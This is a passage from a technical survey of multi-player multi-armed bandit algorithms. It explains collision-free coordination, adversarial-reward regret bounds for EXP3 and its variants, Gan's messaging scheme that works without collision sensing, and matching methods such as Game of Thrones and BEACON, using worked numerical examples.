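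- Back in the first sector, agent 2 has to stay on arm 2, so they play (1, 2).

The agents have swapped places, although the walk ended where it began. Therefore, no map can assign the agents the two best arms everywhere and also avoid collisions at every border.

Bubeck and Budzinski's solution is to let the agents swap back inside the first sector, at a random angle that both know. On either side of this cut lies a narrow strip in which one agent pulls arm 3, the worst arm there:

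| Region, in order around the diagonal | Two best arms | Agent 1 pulls | Agent 2 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sector, before the cut | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strip just before the cut | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Strip just after the cut | 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| First sector, after the cut | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third sector | 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second sector | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

Only one agent changes arms between each row and the next, including from the last row back to the first, and it moves to the arm that neither was using. Agents in neighbouring regions therefore never collide. In round t, each strip has width w = 16√(ln T / t). With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the two agents' estimates are always less than w apart, so neither agent can be a whole strip ahead of the other.

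The agents pay for this in the strips, where they lose 0.5 or 0.6 per round with the means of the running example. Let r be the distance of the true means from the diagonal. The loss in a strip is at most proportional to r, since r measures how much the arms differ. The probability that the random cut passes close to the true means is at most about 3w/r. When the two are multiplied, r cancels, so the expected loss per round is proportional to w, whatever the means are. Adding up w over all rounds gives at most 32√(T ln T), and the full bound on regret is 320√(T ln T). (The proof assumes that two means differ by at most r, but they can differ by √2·r, so the constant should be about 400.)

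In this simplified problem, the agents don't even need shared randomness. They can sweep the cut slowly across the sector on a schedule, instead of fixing it at random, so that it is near the true means for only a small part of the game. Bubeck and Budzinski also prove that the factor √(ln T) is necessary here, but they found no direct way to extend that lower bound to the bandit problem.

### Exploring without collisions

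In the bandit problem, an agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls, so the agents also have to explore without colliding. Bubeck and Budzinski add a strip around each border. Within a strip, an agent that is unsure between two arms alternates between them while the other agent stays on the third. They divide time into blocks of four rounds and swap the agents' roles halfway through each block, so that both agents gather data on all the arms they still need to compare.

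Their theorem for two agents and three arms bounds expected regret by 2^20·√(T ln T) and guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the agents never collide. Each agent needs to see only its own reward. The best earlier bound for this feedback, without further assumptions, was of order T^(3/4). However, 2^20 is about a million, so the new regret bound is worse than the trivial bound of 2T until T reaches about eight trillion rounds.

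This strategy depends on shared randomness. A second theorem gives a strategy that doesn't need it but allows some collisions. Agent 1 alternates between arms 1 and 2 in phases that double in length, and settles on the better one once it is sure. Agent 2 adapts to agent 1's choices. If it receives only zeros from an arm for about 40√(T ln T) rounds, it concludes that agent 1 has settled there. The strategy is deterministic and its regret is still of order √(T ln T), but the agents again use collisions as a signal.

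### Any number of agents and arms

The picture of sectors around a diagonal no longer works with more than three arms, so *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) replaces it with a decision tree. An agent sorts its estimates and splits the arms into a better and a worse group at a large enough gap. It then splits whichever group is still undecided, until it knows the M best arms. Each gap must exceed a random fraction, between 0 and 1/K, of the range of the undecided estimates.

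In the running example, the estimates might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which gives gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 and a range of 0.6. If the random fraction is 1/4, a gap has to exceed 0.15. Only the gap of 0.5 does, so the agent separates the 0.3 arm from the other two and is finished. If the fraction is close to 1/6, the gap of 0.1 is a borderline case that another agent might decide differently, so the agent stops at the current node of the tree and pulls an arm that the plan assigns to it there, which may be a bad one.

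Agents with similar estimates always end up at the same node or at two neighbouring nodes. The plan assigns arms from the top of the tree down, and an agent keeps its arm from one node to the next whenever that arm is still in use. Agents at neighbouring nodes therefore never pull the same arm. The loss from stopping early is proportional to the range of the undecided means, and the probability of stopping early is inversely proportional to that range, so the range cancels in the expected loss, as r did before.

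The theorem states that, for any means, a strategy with shared randomness has expected regret of at most order

M · K^(11/2) · √(T ln T),

and that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the agents never collide. The agents use shared randomness for the fractions and also, in every round, to shuffle the arms assigned to undecided nodes, so that everyone keeps exploring. Any public source of random numbers will do, such as the weather. An opponent who chooses the means may see the same source, but has to choose before the numbers appear.

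Doubling the number of arms multiplies this bound by about 45. The agents begin by rotating over all the arms for 10⁹·K·ln(KT) rounds. With three arms, a game has to last about 79 billion rounds for them to get past this phase. The theorem shows that √T-type regret is possible without collisions, but the strategy is not practical in this form.

### Doing better when the gap is large

By forcing collisions, agents can achieve regret of order 1/Δ for every gap Δ between the M-th best arm and the next, ignoring factors of M, K and ln T. Liu and Sellke prove that agents cannot achieve this without any communication. Their proof again uses the walk around the diagonal. On any circle around it, some pair of neighbouring points must lead to a collision or to a bad arm, even if every agent sees draws from all the arms.

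They also determine what is possible instead. The designer of an algorithm chooses a decreasing sequence of gaps Δ_0, Δ_1, …, from 1 down to 1/√T. If the true gap lies between Δ_(j+1) and Δ_j, regret is of order 1/(Δ_j · Δ_(j+1)), up to factors of M, K and ln T. Every algorithm without communication is subject to a matching lower bound for some such sequence. For a million rounds, the possibilities include:

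| Sequence of gaps | Regret if Δ = 0.5 | If Δ = 0.05 | If Δ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 8 | 512 | 131,000 |
| With communication | 2 | 20 | 500 |

The first row is the √T guarantee, and the third is roughly 1/Δ². Improving the guarantee for large gaps worsens it for small ones, so Liu and Sellke advise against doing so unless the designer is confident that the gap is large.

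The algorithm adds regions to the map in which the M best arms are already clear. Agents inside these regions lose nothing, but strips must surround the regions too. This makes the strips' positions more predictable, so means with a small gap are more likely to fall into a strip.

### What the agents have to agree on

All these methods need a common clock, ranks and a known number of agents. They differ in what else they assume:

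| Method | Further assumptions | Collisions | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Exploration (Boursier and Perchet) | Agents see the arm's draw even when they collide | A finite expected number | M times the controller's bound, for large T |
| Random cut (Bubeck and Budzinski) | M = 2, K = 3, shared randomness | None* | 2^20·√(T ln T) |
| Doubling phases (Bubeck and Budzinski) | M = 2, K = 3 | Some | Order √(T ln T) |
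| Decision tree (Bubeck and colleagues) | Shared randomness | None* | Order MK^(11/2)·√(T ln T) |
| Decision tree with clear cases (Liu and Sellke) | Shared randomness, a chosen sequence of gaps | None* | Order MK⁶ ln²(KT) / (Δ_j · Δ_(j+1)) |

\* With probability at least 1 − 1/T.

Agents that never collide don't depend on what feedback a collision would give. Liu and Sellke point out that their guarantee would hold even if an adversary chose what colliding agents see.

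Agents need to know their ranks and M before Alternate Exploration begins. Boursier and Perchet's full algorithm finds both by observing collisions, which adds regret of order MK³ ln T / μ_(K), where μ_(K) is the mean of the worst arm. Shared randomness is harder to replace. Gan has one agent privately pick a row from a public table of random numbers, but that agent must use forced collisions to tell the others which row it picked. Bubeck and Budzinski left open whether bandit agents can have √(T ln T) regret with neither shared randomness nor collisions.

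## When rewards are set by an adversary

In the models so far, each arm has a fixed mean reward. A real radio channel may break down or fade, and an agent that has settled on it for good then keeps losing. The adversarial model therefore drops the means. Each arm k offers a reward X_k(t) between 0 and 1 in round t, the rewards may follow any pattern at all, and a regret bound has to hold for every pattern. Researchers describe this as a game against an adversary who picks the rewards, and they distinguish two cases:

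- An **oblivious** adversary fixes all the rewards before the first round. This adversary may know the agents' algorithm, but not the random numbers they will draw.
- An **adaptive** adversary chooses each round's rewards after seeing what the agents did in earlier rounds.

Adversarial rewards have no fixed means, so regret compares the agents with the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the sharing setting, this is the arm with the highest total reward, with all M agents on it. In the collision setting, it is the M different arms with the highest totals. This benchmark is modest because a fixed choice can earn much less than switching between arms. If one arm gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and another gives 1 in even rounds, an agent that earns T/2 over T rounds has no regret, although it could have earned T by alternating.

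An agent has to randomize its choices to do well against an adversary. Suppose there are two arms and the agent's algorithm is deterministic. An adversary who knows the algorithm can work out each pull in advance and set that arm's reward to 0 and the other's to 1. Over T rounds, the agent gets no reward, while one of the arms yields at least T/2 in total.

### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm for one agent is EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002. It is easiest to describe with losses, where the loss of a pull is 1 minus its reward:

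1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. Pull an arm at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and observe its loss.
3. Estimate the loss of the pulled arm as the observed loss divided by the probability of pulling that arm. Estimate the loss of every other arm as 0.
4. Multiply each arm's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is a small learning rate, and return to step 2.

With three arms, each starts with probability 1/3. If the agent pulls the second arm and loses 0.5, the estimate is 1.5. With η = 0.1, the arm's weight falls to 0.86 and its probability to 0.30. (When Boursier and Perchet describe EXP3, they use rewards but keep the minus sign in the exponent, which would favour the worst arms.)

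Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average. An arm with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. But estimates that jump between 0 and 5 are noisy, and the noise adds to the regret. In the form that Bar-On and Mansour give, regret is at most

ln K / η + (η/2) · E[sum over rounds and arms of p · (estimated loss)²],

where p is the probability of pulling the arm. For a lone agent, each term in the sum is at most 1 on average, so the whole sum is at most KT. The best choice of η then gives a regret of at most √(2KT ln K), or about 2,600 for three arms and a million rounds.

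### Sharing reduces the noise

An agent that hears other agents' losses can use them in its estimates. It now divides by q, the probability that at least one of the agents it hears from pulls the arm. Each term in the sum is then at most p/q on average. If n agents all use the same probabilities, q = 1 − (1 − p)^n, and adding up p/q over the arms gives at most about 1.6 · (1 + K/n). Each agent's regret is therefore of order

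√((1 + K/n) · T ln K).

With 100 arms, the factor 1 + K/n is 101 for one agent, 11 for ten agents and 2 for 100 agents. Adding more agents hardly helps after that. Everyone who pulls an arm in the same round sees the same reward, so even a large group learns at most the reward of every arm in that round. An agent with that much information still has a worst-case regret of order √(T ln K). When rewards are random and each agent gets a separate draw, this lower limit does not apply, and the regret per agent can keep falling as the group grows.

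In a network, news from distant agents arrives late. In Exp3-Coop, the algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, agents send their neighbours the arm they pulled, its loss and their current probabilities, which the recipients need to compute q. Messages travel one step per round and expire after d steps. In round t, each agent updates its weights with the losses from round t − d, since by then it has heard from everyone within d steps. The average regret per agent is of order

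√((d + 1 + (K/M) · α_d) · T ln K),

where α_d is, as with random rewards, the largest number of agents with no two within d steps of each other. A longer message lifetime brings in more observations but makes them older. For 100 agents in a circle and 100 arms, the best lifetime is about nine steps:

| Lifetime d | α_d | d + 1 + α_d | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no messages) | 100 | 101 | 10.0 |
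| 1 | 50 | 52 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 52 | 7.2 |

Old information adds little regret because EXP3 changes its probabilities slowly. With a small enough learning rate, no arm's probability grows by more than a factor of 1 + 1/d per round, so an agent that is d rounds behind still acts much as it would with fresh data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is of order √((K + d)T), up to logarithms, for a single agent that learns each loss d rounds late. A simpler method, running d + 1 copies of EXP3 in turn, gives √((d + 1)KT). With 100 arms and a delay of nine rounds, the second bound is about three times the first.

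Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also suggest d = √K for agents that know nothing about their network. This gives an average regret of order K^(1/4)·√(T ln K). They state this bound for any connected network and any number of agents, but it can't hold for very small groups, because a single agent counts as a connected network and can't do better than √(KT). Their argument holds only when there are at least about √K agents.

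Average regret can be low even when some agents do badly. Bar-On and Mansour bound each agent's regret separately. For an agent with n neighbours, counting itself, the bound is of order √((1 + K/n)T), up to logarithms. Their method divides the network into regions, each with a well-connected agent at its centre. The centre runs EXP3 with its neighbours' observations, and the neighbours copy its probabilities, so they all draw from the same distribution, as in the calculation above. Agents farther out copy from a neighbour closer to the centre, so they use slightly older probabilities.

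If an agent is s steps from its centre and the centre has N neighbours, the agent has the same regret bound as one with e^(−s/6)N neighbours. With at least 100 arms, an agent with ten neighbours therefore gets a better regret bound by copying a centre that has 100, even from 13 steps away. The agents don't need to know the shape of the network in advance, though finding the regions during play adds a logarithmic factor.

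### Why an adaptive adversary defeats agents that collide

Copying a neighbour's probabilities is dangerous if agents can collide, because once EXP3 puts most of its weight on one arm, two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities will nearly always collide. They could avoid this by settling on separate arms, but an adaptive adversary can then see which arms those are. Bubeck and colleagues used this dilemma to prove that two agents with three arms and no shared randomness have regret of at least T/32 against such an adversary, even if they can sense collisions.

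The adversary knows the algorithm and everything that has happened, and so can compute each agent's probabilities for the next round:

1. If some agent will pull a particular arm with probability at least 3/4, the adversary gives that arm a loss of 1 and the others a loss of 0. The agents lose at least 3/4 on average.
2. Otherwise, each agent has at least two arms with probabilities of 1/8 or more. There are only three arms, so the agents have one of these in common, and they collide on it with probability at least 1/64. The adversary sets all losses to 0, but a collision still costs each agent 1, so they lose at least 1/32 on average.
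3. Suppose the first case occurs in τ rounds. The three arms then have a total loss of τ between them, so the best two have at most 2τ/3. The regret is at least (3/4 − 2/3)·τ + (T − τ)/32, which is never less than T/32.

Each agent has to be predictable to the other but not to the adversary. They could achieve this with shared random numbers hidden from the adversary, a case the proof doesn't cover.

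This result contradicts a remark in Alatur, Levy and Krause (2019), *Multi-Player Bandits: The Adversarial Case*, which suggests that a standard technique would extend their algorithm to adaptive adversaries. The algorithm's agents stay on the same arms for long periods, so an adaptive adversary only has to give those arms low rewards.

### Progress against an oblivious adversary

An oblivious adversary can't react to the agents' choices, so agents can stay on one arm for a while. The first algorithms used this to coordinate. In one by Bande and Veeravalli, which Boursier and Perchet describe, agents divide the game into blocks of about √T rounds. In each block, an agent draws arms from its own EXP3 probabilities until it finds a free one, then stays there until the block ends. The regret is of order T^(3/4).

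Alatur and colleagues reduced this to T^(2/3) by having one coordinator run a version of EXP3 over sets of M arms. At the start of each block, the coordinator draws a set and assigns each of the other agents an arm from it. The coordinator waits on agent 2's arm while agent 2 tries the arms in turn. When they collide, agent 2 knows its arm, and the coordinator moves on to agent 3. Communicating all the assignments takes (M − 1)K rounds per block.

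The block length τ affects two sources of regret. Coordination adds about M²K·T/τ, which shrinks as blocks get longer. But the coordinator learns only once per block, which adds about M·√(KTτ), ignoring logarithms, and this term grows with τ. The best τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives regret of order M^(4/3)·K^(2/3)·T^(2/3). For two agents, three arms and a million rounds, τ is about 220 and the full bound is about 216,000.

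In simulations with four agents, eight arms and 240,000 rounds, Alatur and colleagues compared their coordinator-based algorithm with Musical Chairs, whose agents never leave an arm once they have settled. When the arms' mean rewards were fixed, Musical Chairs did much better. Its regret stopped growing soon after 3,000 rounds, while the coordinator-based algorithm's regret grew until the end. But when two of the four good arms failed partway through, the regret of Musical Chairs began to climb, and the coordinator-based algorithm adapted.

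### Why T^(2/3) looked like a barrier

The exponent 2/3 also appears in a problem with only one agent, which loses 1 unit of reward each time it switches arms. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) explains why. The adversary makes one of two arms better by about T^(−1/3) per round, or 0.01 in a game of a million rounds, and hides the difference under a random drift that affects both arms equally. The agent can see the difference only by comparing the arms at nearly the same time, which means switching between them. It needs about T^(2/3) switches to find the better arm, and so loses about T^(2/3) in reward from switching. If it switches far less often, it loses about T^(−1/3) per round, which adds up to the same amount over T rounds.

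Their proof allowed unbounded losses. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved the same rate for losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) found the exact order, K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) / (ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3), unless T is very small. An agent that sees the losses of all arms can instead keep regret plus fees to √(T ln K).

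Agents that collide seem to be in the same position as a single agent that is penalized for switching arms. Whenever one of them switches, it has to tell the others, and each message reduces the agents' reward.

### One slow agent and one fast agent

Two agents have an advantage over one because they see two arms in the same round and can compare arms without both moving. Bubeck and colleagues used this to achieve √T regret for two agents with collision sensing. Alice, the slow agent, changes arms only about √T times and tells Bob each time through forced collisions. Bob, the fast agent, runs a version of EXP3 on the remaining arms. He can change arms every round without telling Alice because he knows which arm she is on and avoids it.

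Alice still has to follow probabilities that change in every round, and she does this with a method called the shrinking dartboard. Suppose her probabilities for the three arms were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and should now be 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. No probability has shrunk by more than 4%, so she keeps her current arm with probability 0.96. Otherwise, she redraws, taking the second arm with probability 0.55 and the third with probability 0.45. Her chance of being on the second arm is then 0.96 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.31, as required, and the other two are also correct. This gives her exactly the new probabilities, while she changes arms with probability at most 0.04.

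This fails for an agent that learns only from its own pulls. Its new probabilities depend on the loss it just saw, and therefore on the arm it is holding, which makes the calculation invalid. Bubeck and colleagues solve this by recording at most one of the two agents' losses in each round. The agents use shared random numbers to decide which loss to record, with probabilities chosen so that the record can't be used to tell who pulled the arm. Alice is also more likely than Bob to take an arm that looks much better than the rest, because Bob would rarely explore other arms if that one were available to him.

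The regret is of order K²·√(T ln K ln T). The agents don't need shared randomness in advance. Alice can send Bob a short random number through collisions, and both can expand it into a long sequence using a fixed rule.

Bubeck and colleagues could not find a way for the agents to exchange messages when they can't sense collisions. Their algorithm instead reserves one arm for Bob and has Alice hold each of her arms for a fixed block of about √T rounds. In each block, Bob starts on the reserved arm and occasionally tries others. If he gets a positive reward from an arm, Alice can't be on it, so he adds it to his list of safe arms. This gives a regret of order K·T^(3/4).

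In this scheme, Alice uses an algorithm with low *swap regret*, which means that, besides having low regret, she couldn't have gained much by replacing one arm with another wherever she played it. Low regret alone isn't enough, because it can leave Bob with too little reward. Suppose the first arm gives a reward of 1 in the first and last thirds of the game, the second arm does so in the middle and last thirds, and the third arm never does. If Alice plays the three arms in order, one in each third, she earns 2T/3, as much as the best fixed arm, so she has no regret. But Bob can then earn only in the last third, and the pair earns T instead of the 4T/3 that they would earn on the first two arms. Alice's swap regret is high, because she would have gained T/3 by replacing the third arm with the first.

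With more agents, each needs blocks of a different length, and the regret grows to order M·K^(3/2)·T^(1−1/(2M)). For ten agents, the exponent is 0.95, only slightly below the exponent of 1 for agents that don't learn. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that even two agents with neither collision sensing nor shared randomness could not achieve regret better than T^(2/3).

### Gan's theorem

In October 2026, Gan refuted the conjecture. For any number of agents M from 2 to K − 1, there is a strategy with a regret of at most order

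M^(3/2) · √(KT) · (log(KMT))²

against every oblivious adversary, with no collision sensing and no shared randomness. The agents know M, K, T and their ranks, and share a clock. A central controller's best possible regret is of order √(MKT) in long games, so the new bound has the right dependence on K and T, apart from logarithms, and is larger by a factor of M. Here is how the known results compare:

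| Result | Collision sensing | Agents | Growth with T | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bande and Veeravalli | Yes | M | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Alatur and colleagues | Yes | M | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Yes | 2 | √T | 1,000 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | No | 2 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | No | 10 | T^(0.95) | 501,000 |
| Gan | No | M | √T | 1,000 |

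(The last column leaves out logarithms and all factors that depend on M and K.)

Gan's strategy again has fast and slow agents. One agent, the coordinator, explores and can change arms in every round, while the other M − 1 agents, the followers, keep the same arms for long periods. The coordinator's exploration requires no messages, so the argument from switching costs no longer applies. The followers still need messages when they change arms, and the adversary can interfere with these messages.

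### Messages that the adversary can delay but not forge

When rewards are random, an agent without collision sensing can recognise a collision by a long run of zeros. This is unreliable when an adversary sets the rewards, because the adversary can produce a run of zeros of any length. Shi and Shen dealt with this by assuming a limit on such runs. According to Boursier and Perchet, if no arm gives zero reward for more than about T^a rounds in a row, and the agents know a, the agents' regret is of order T^((2+a)/3).

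Gan's agents don't need a limit, because they ignore zeros and learn only from positive rewards. In each round, a schedule known to the agents selects random bits of the sender's message, and the sender checks whether their sum is odd (1) or even (0). The schedule also determines whether the sender flips this result. The sender then chooses the receiver's arm if the final result is 0 and stays away if it is 1. A positive reward proves that the sender stayed away, so it gives the receiver one equation about the message. The flips ensure that the sender stays away half the time, whatever the message is.

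Suppose the message is 101, with bits a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1:

| Round | Bits in the sum | Flip | Result | Sender | Receiver's reward | Receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | No | 1 | Stays away | Positive | a + b is odd |
| 2 | b | No | 0 | Joins | Zero | Nothing |
| 3 | b, c | No | 1 | Stays away | Zero, set by the adversary | Nothing |
| 4 | b | Yes | 1 | Stays away | Positive | b is 0 |
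| 5 | b, c | No | 1 | Stays away | Positive | b + c is odd |

The receiver solves the three equations and gets b = 0, a = 1 and c = 1. The adversary's zero in round 3 delayed the message but could not change it. In practice, the receiver collects more equations than there are bits. A wrong message satisfies each new equation with probability 1/2, so a few dozen extra equations make an error very unlikely.

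### Delay without regret

An adversary can still block a message for any number of rounds by setting every reward to zero. But the benchmark's reward is also zero in those rounds, so the agents incur no regret. Gan therefore measures delay by the number of arms with a positive reward instead of the number of rounds.

Let g be the number of arms with a positive reward in a given round. The benchmark earns at most g in that round, so the regret is at most g. The receiver gets a useful equation with probability at least

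1/4 × 1/(M − 1) × 1/2 × g/K = g / (8(M − 1)K).

The four factors are the probabilities that the round is for messages in the right direction, that it is this follower's turn, that the sender stays away, and that the receiver's arm has a positive reward. Both the possible regret and the chance of progress are proportional to g, so the expected regret for each equation is at most 8(M − 1)K, whatever the adversary does. With two agents and three arms, that is 24. If the adversary sets all rewards to zero for 100,000 rounds, the agents make no progress but incur no regret. If one arm gives a reward of 1 in every round, their regret may grow by up to 1 per round, but they get a useful equation every 24 rounds on average.

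Each time the coordinator assigns new arms and collects reports from all followers, it adds regret of order MK, up to logarithmic factors. The coordinator chooses sets of M arms by exponential weights and uses the shrinking dartboard algorithm for the followers' arms, so it needs only about √(MT/K) new assignments in the whole game. Together, these rounds add regret of order M^(3/2)·√(KT), again up to logarithmic factors.

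For the dartboard to work, the record of past rewards must not reveal which arms the followers hold. A follower pulls its arm in nearly every round, while the coordinator pulls each of the other arms less often. The agents therefore discard observations at random so that an arm's reward is equally likely to enter the record whoever holds the arm. The coordinator receives the followers' records late, but can use them to reconstruct what the weights would have been in every earlier round.

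### Agreeing on a row of a public table

All of this requires a random schedule that the agents know and the adversary can't predict. Gan replaces shared randomness with a public table in which each row is a complete schedule for the game. The adversary may read the whole table, but only after it has fixed the rewards does the coordinator privately pick a row at random, and the agents use that row.

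The table has roughly T² rows, so a row number takes only about 2·log₂ T bits. One table is enough for all possible rewards. For any given set of rewards, a random table is extremely unlikely to have an average regret over its rows much higher than expected. Gan rounds the rewards to a finite number of values, and this probability is so small that its sum over every possible set of rounded rewards is still small.

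Bubeck and colleagues removed shared randomness in a similar way, but their agents could send the short random number through collisions they could sense. Gan's agents face a circular problem, since they need the schedule to exchange messages and need messages to agree on the schedule. They solve it in short blocks:

1. In each block, every follower that doesn't yet know the row becomes active with probability 1/M. An active follower chooses an arm and an identification number, then stays on the arm or leaves it according to a public pattern for that number.
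2. The coordinator picks an arm at random. If it has picked the same arm as a single active follower, its positive rewards show when the follower was away, which narrows down the identification number.
3. The coordinator then leaves the arm in a pattern that depends on the chosen row and on the follower's number. The follower's positive rewards rule out every row that doesn't fit.

Most attempts fail because the two agents are on different arms or several followers are active. A failed attempt is still useful, since the follower collects rewards and becomes more likely to choose arms with high rewards. Because the followers can't confirm that they know the row, the coordinator counts its own positive rewards and starts the main phase once it has enough that all followers almost certainly know the row. This start-up phase adds the second logarithmic factor to the bound.

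### What the proof requires in practice

Gan's strategy settles what is possible but is far from usable. Ignoring factors of M, K and log T, the table has about T^(9/2) entries, or 10^27 for a million rounds. Gan chose the constants to keep the proof simple, and they are enormous. With two agents and three arms, the coordinator's threshold for ending the start-up phase is so high that the main phase can't begin in games of fewer than about 10^17 rounds.

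The mathematical results, except those on computing time and memory, are formalized in the proof checker Lean. Gan used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to help develop the public table and design the start-up phase, and the models Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to help draft and revise the text.

It is still unknown whether agents without a controller must lose the extra factor of M. Gan also asks whether one algorithm, without knowing how rewards are set, could have logarithmic regret when they are random and √T regret when an adversary sets them.

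### What separates the two settings here

When rewards are random, agents in the two settings have to learn different things and the minimum regret can differ greatly, but this difference almost disappears when rewards are adversarial. Suppose ten agents play 100 arms for a million rounds. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound on their group regret is about 33,200 if they share all observations immediately and never interfere, and about 31,600 if a controller keeps them on separate arms. In general, for M agents, K arms and T rounds, the bounds are √((M² + MK)T) and √(MKT), which differ by a factor of at most √2 when there are no more agents than arms.

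If communication fails in the sharing setting, an agent can still run EXP3 on its own data, with regret of order √(KT ln K). Versions of EXP3 have similar guarantees against an adaptive adversary. In the collision setting, an agent can't safely ignore the others, because its reward also depends on which arms they choose. Gan's agents can coordinate well enough to keep regret near √T against an oblivious adversary. Against an adaptive one, two agents with three arms and no shared randomness lose at least T/32, no matter how they learn.

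## When agents value arms differently, or arms choose between agents

In most of the models so far, an arm has the same mean for every agent. This is rarely true of radio channels, since a channel that works well for one device may be weak for another farther from the receiver. We write μ_k^m for the mean of arm k when agent m pulls it.

In the sharing setting, agents lose most of their reason to share observations when the same arm has a different mean for each of them. Each agent's benchmark is its own best arm, and other agents' observations don't help it estimate that arm's mean unless the agents' values are related. In the collision setting, the agents still have to divide the arms among themselves, and the right arm for one agent now depends on what the others would earn from it.

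### Why agents need to compare values

Suppose two agents value two arms as follows:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If agent 1 takes arm 1 and agent 2 takes arm 2, together they earn 1.0 per round. If they swap, they earn 1.7, but agent 1 would refuse because it would earn 0.1 less. The first matching is therefore Pareto-optimal, since no other matching gives one agent more without giving another less. The benchmark for group regret is the optimal matching, the one with the highest total, and a Pareto-optimal matching can earn far less.

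To find the optimal matching, the agents have to learn how much each of them values each arm, because comparing rankings isn't enough. If agent 2 valued arm 2 at 0.85 instead of 0.1, both agents would still prefer arm 1, but the first matching would now have the higher total value, 1.75 against 1.7.

In Musical Chairs, an agent can take any free good arm, but when the means differ between agents, the optimal matching usually gives each agent a particular arm. A controller who knew all M·K means could find this matching quickly with the Hungarian algorithm, even though ten agents and ten arms allow 3.6 million matchings. Without a controller, each agent knows only its own K means.

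### Game of Thrones

Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, found a way for agents to reach the optimal matching without sending any data. The agents don't need to know T or the number of agents. They only have to recognise their own collisions, which they can do from the reward alone if it is never exactly zero otherwise. They divide the game into epochs, and epoch k has three phases:

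1. **Exploration.** For c_1·k^δ rounds, each agent pulls arms at random and estimates its own means from the rounds without collisions.
2. **Game of Thrones.** For c_2·k^δ rounds, the agents follow the random process described below.
3. **Exploitation.** For c_3·2^k rounds, each agent pulls the arm that it settled on most often in recent Game of Thrones phases.

During the second phase, each agent has a current arm and is in one of two states, called content and discontent. Let u be its estimated mean for the arm it has just pulled, and u_max its highest estimated mean. The process also uses a small number ε and a constant c:

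- A content agent pulls its current arm with probability 1 − ε^c, and otherwise tries another arm at random. A discontent agent picks any arm at random.
- A content agent that pulls its current arm without colliding stays content.
- An agent that collides becomes discontent.
- In all other cases, the agent adopts the arm it has just pulled. It becomes content with probability (u/u_max) · ε^(u_max − u), and otherwise discontent.

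With ε = 0.01 and the values in the table, either agent is certain to become content after pulling arm 1 alone. On arm 2, the probability is 56% for agent 1 but 0.3% for agent 2. If agent 1 has settled on arm 1, agent 2 therefore remains discontent and soon tries arm 1. The collision makes agent 1 discontent too, and both agents search again.

No agent knows the group's total, but the process still favours matchings with a high total. The probability that all agents accept a matching is the product of their separate probabilities, and this product contains the factor

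ε^(sum of all agents' u_max − total value of the matching).

The exponent is 0.1 for the better matching in the table and 0.8 for the worse one. Once all agents are content, they leave a matching only through rare experiments, so they spend most of their time in the matching they accept most easily. With c = 1, the two agents need about nine rounds to settle after both become discontent. They settle on the better matching about 99% of the time and stay in it for about 50 rounds, so they spend more than 80% of the phase in it. Each agent can identify its arm by counting as long as this share is above half.

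Bistritz and Leshem prove that, for a small enough ε and a large enough T, regret is at most

4 · μ_max · (c_1 + c_2) · M · (log₂(T/c_3 + 2))^(1+δ),

where μ_max is the largest mean in the table. The parameter δ can be any positive number. It makes the first two phases grow, so that they eventually become long enough whatever the means are. Agents that know enough about the problem can choose c_1 and c_2 accordingly and set δ to zero.

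ε and c are harder to choose. How small ε must be depends on the number of agents and arms and on the means, which the designer doesn't normally know. c must exceed the difference between the sum of the agents' highest values and the optimal total. In the table, this difference is 0.1. If c is too large, agents hardly ever experiment, and the process takes a long time to leave a bad matching.

Bistritz and Leshem simulated three agents who all valued the same arm most, at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. In the optimal matching, the first agent gets that arm and the other two get arms they value at 0.25 and 0.4. From the third epoch on, the agents played this matching in every exploitation phase. Their regret lay between 400 log₂ T and 700 log₂ T, while the theorem's factor in front of the logarithm is about 70,000 for these settings. Regret was similar for values of ε across four orders of magnitude, so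 the choice of ε may matter less than the theorem suggests. Bistritz and Leshem acknowledge that the process may take a long time to converge when there are many agents.

Magesh and Veeravalli use a similar process in their model of shared arms, where an agent must estimate from its rewards how many others are on its arm before it can decide whether to become content.

### BEACON

With forced collisions, agents can send their estimates to a leader, who then computes the best matching. *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players* introduced such a method, known as METC, which rules out bad matchings step by step. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits*, improved on it with BEACON, short for "batched exploration with adaptive communication". After the agents have acquired ranks, each epoch of BEACON goes as follows:

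1. Followers update the leader on any arm for which their number of pulls has reached a new power of two.
2. The leader computes an upper confidence bound for every pair of agent and arm. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching with the highest sum of these bounds.
3. The leader sends each follower its arm.
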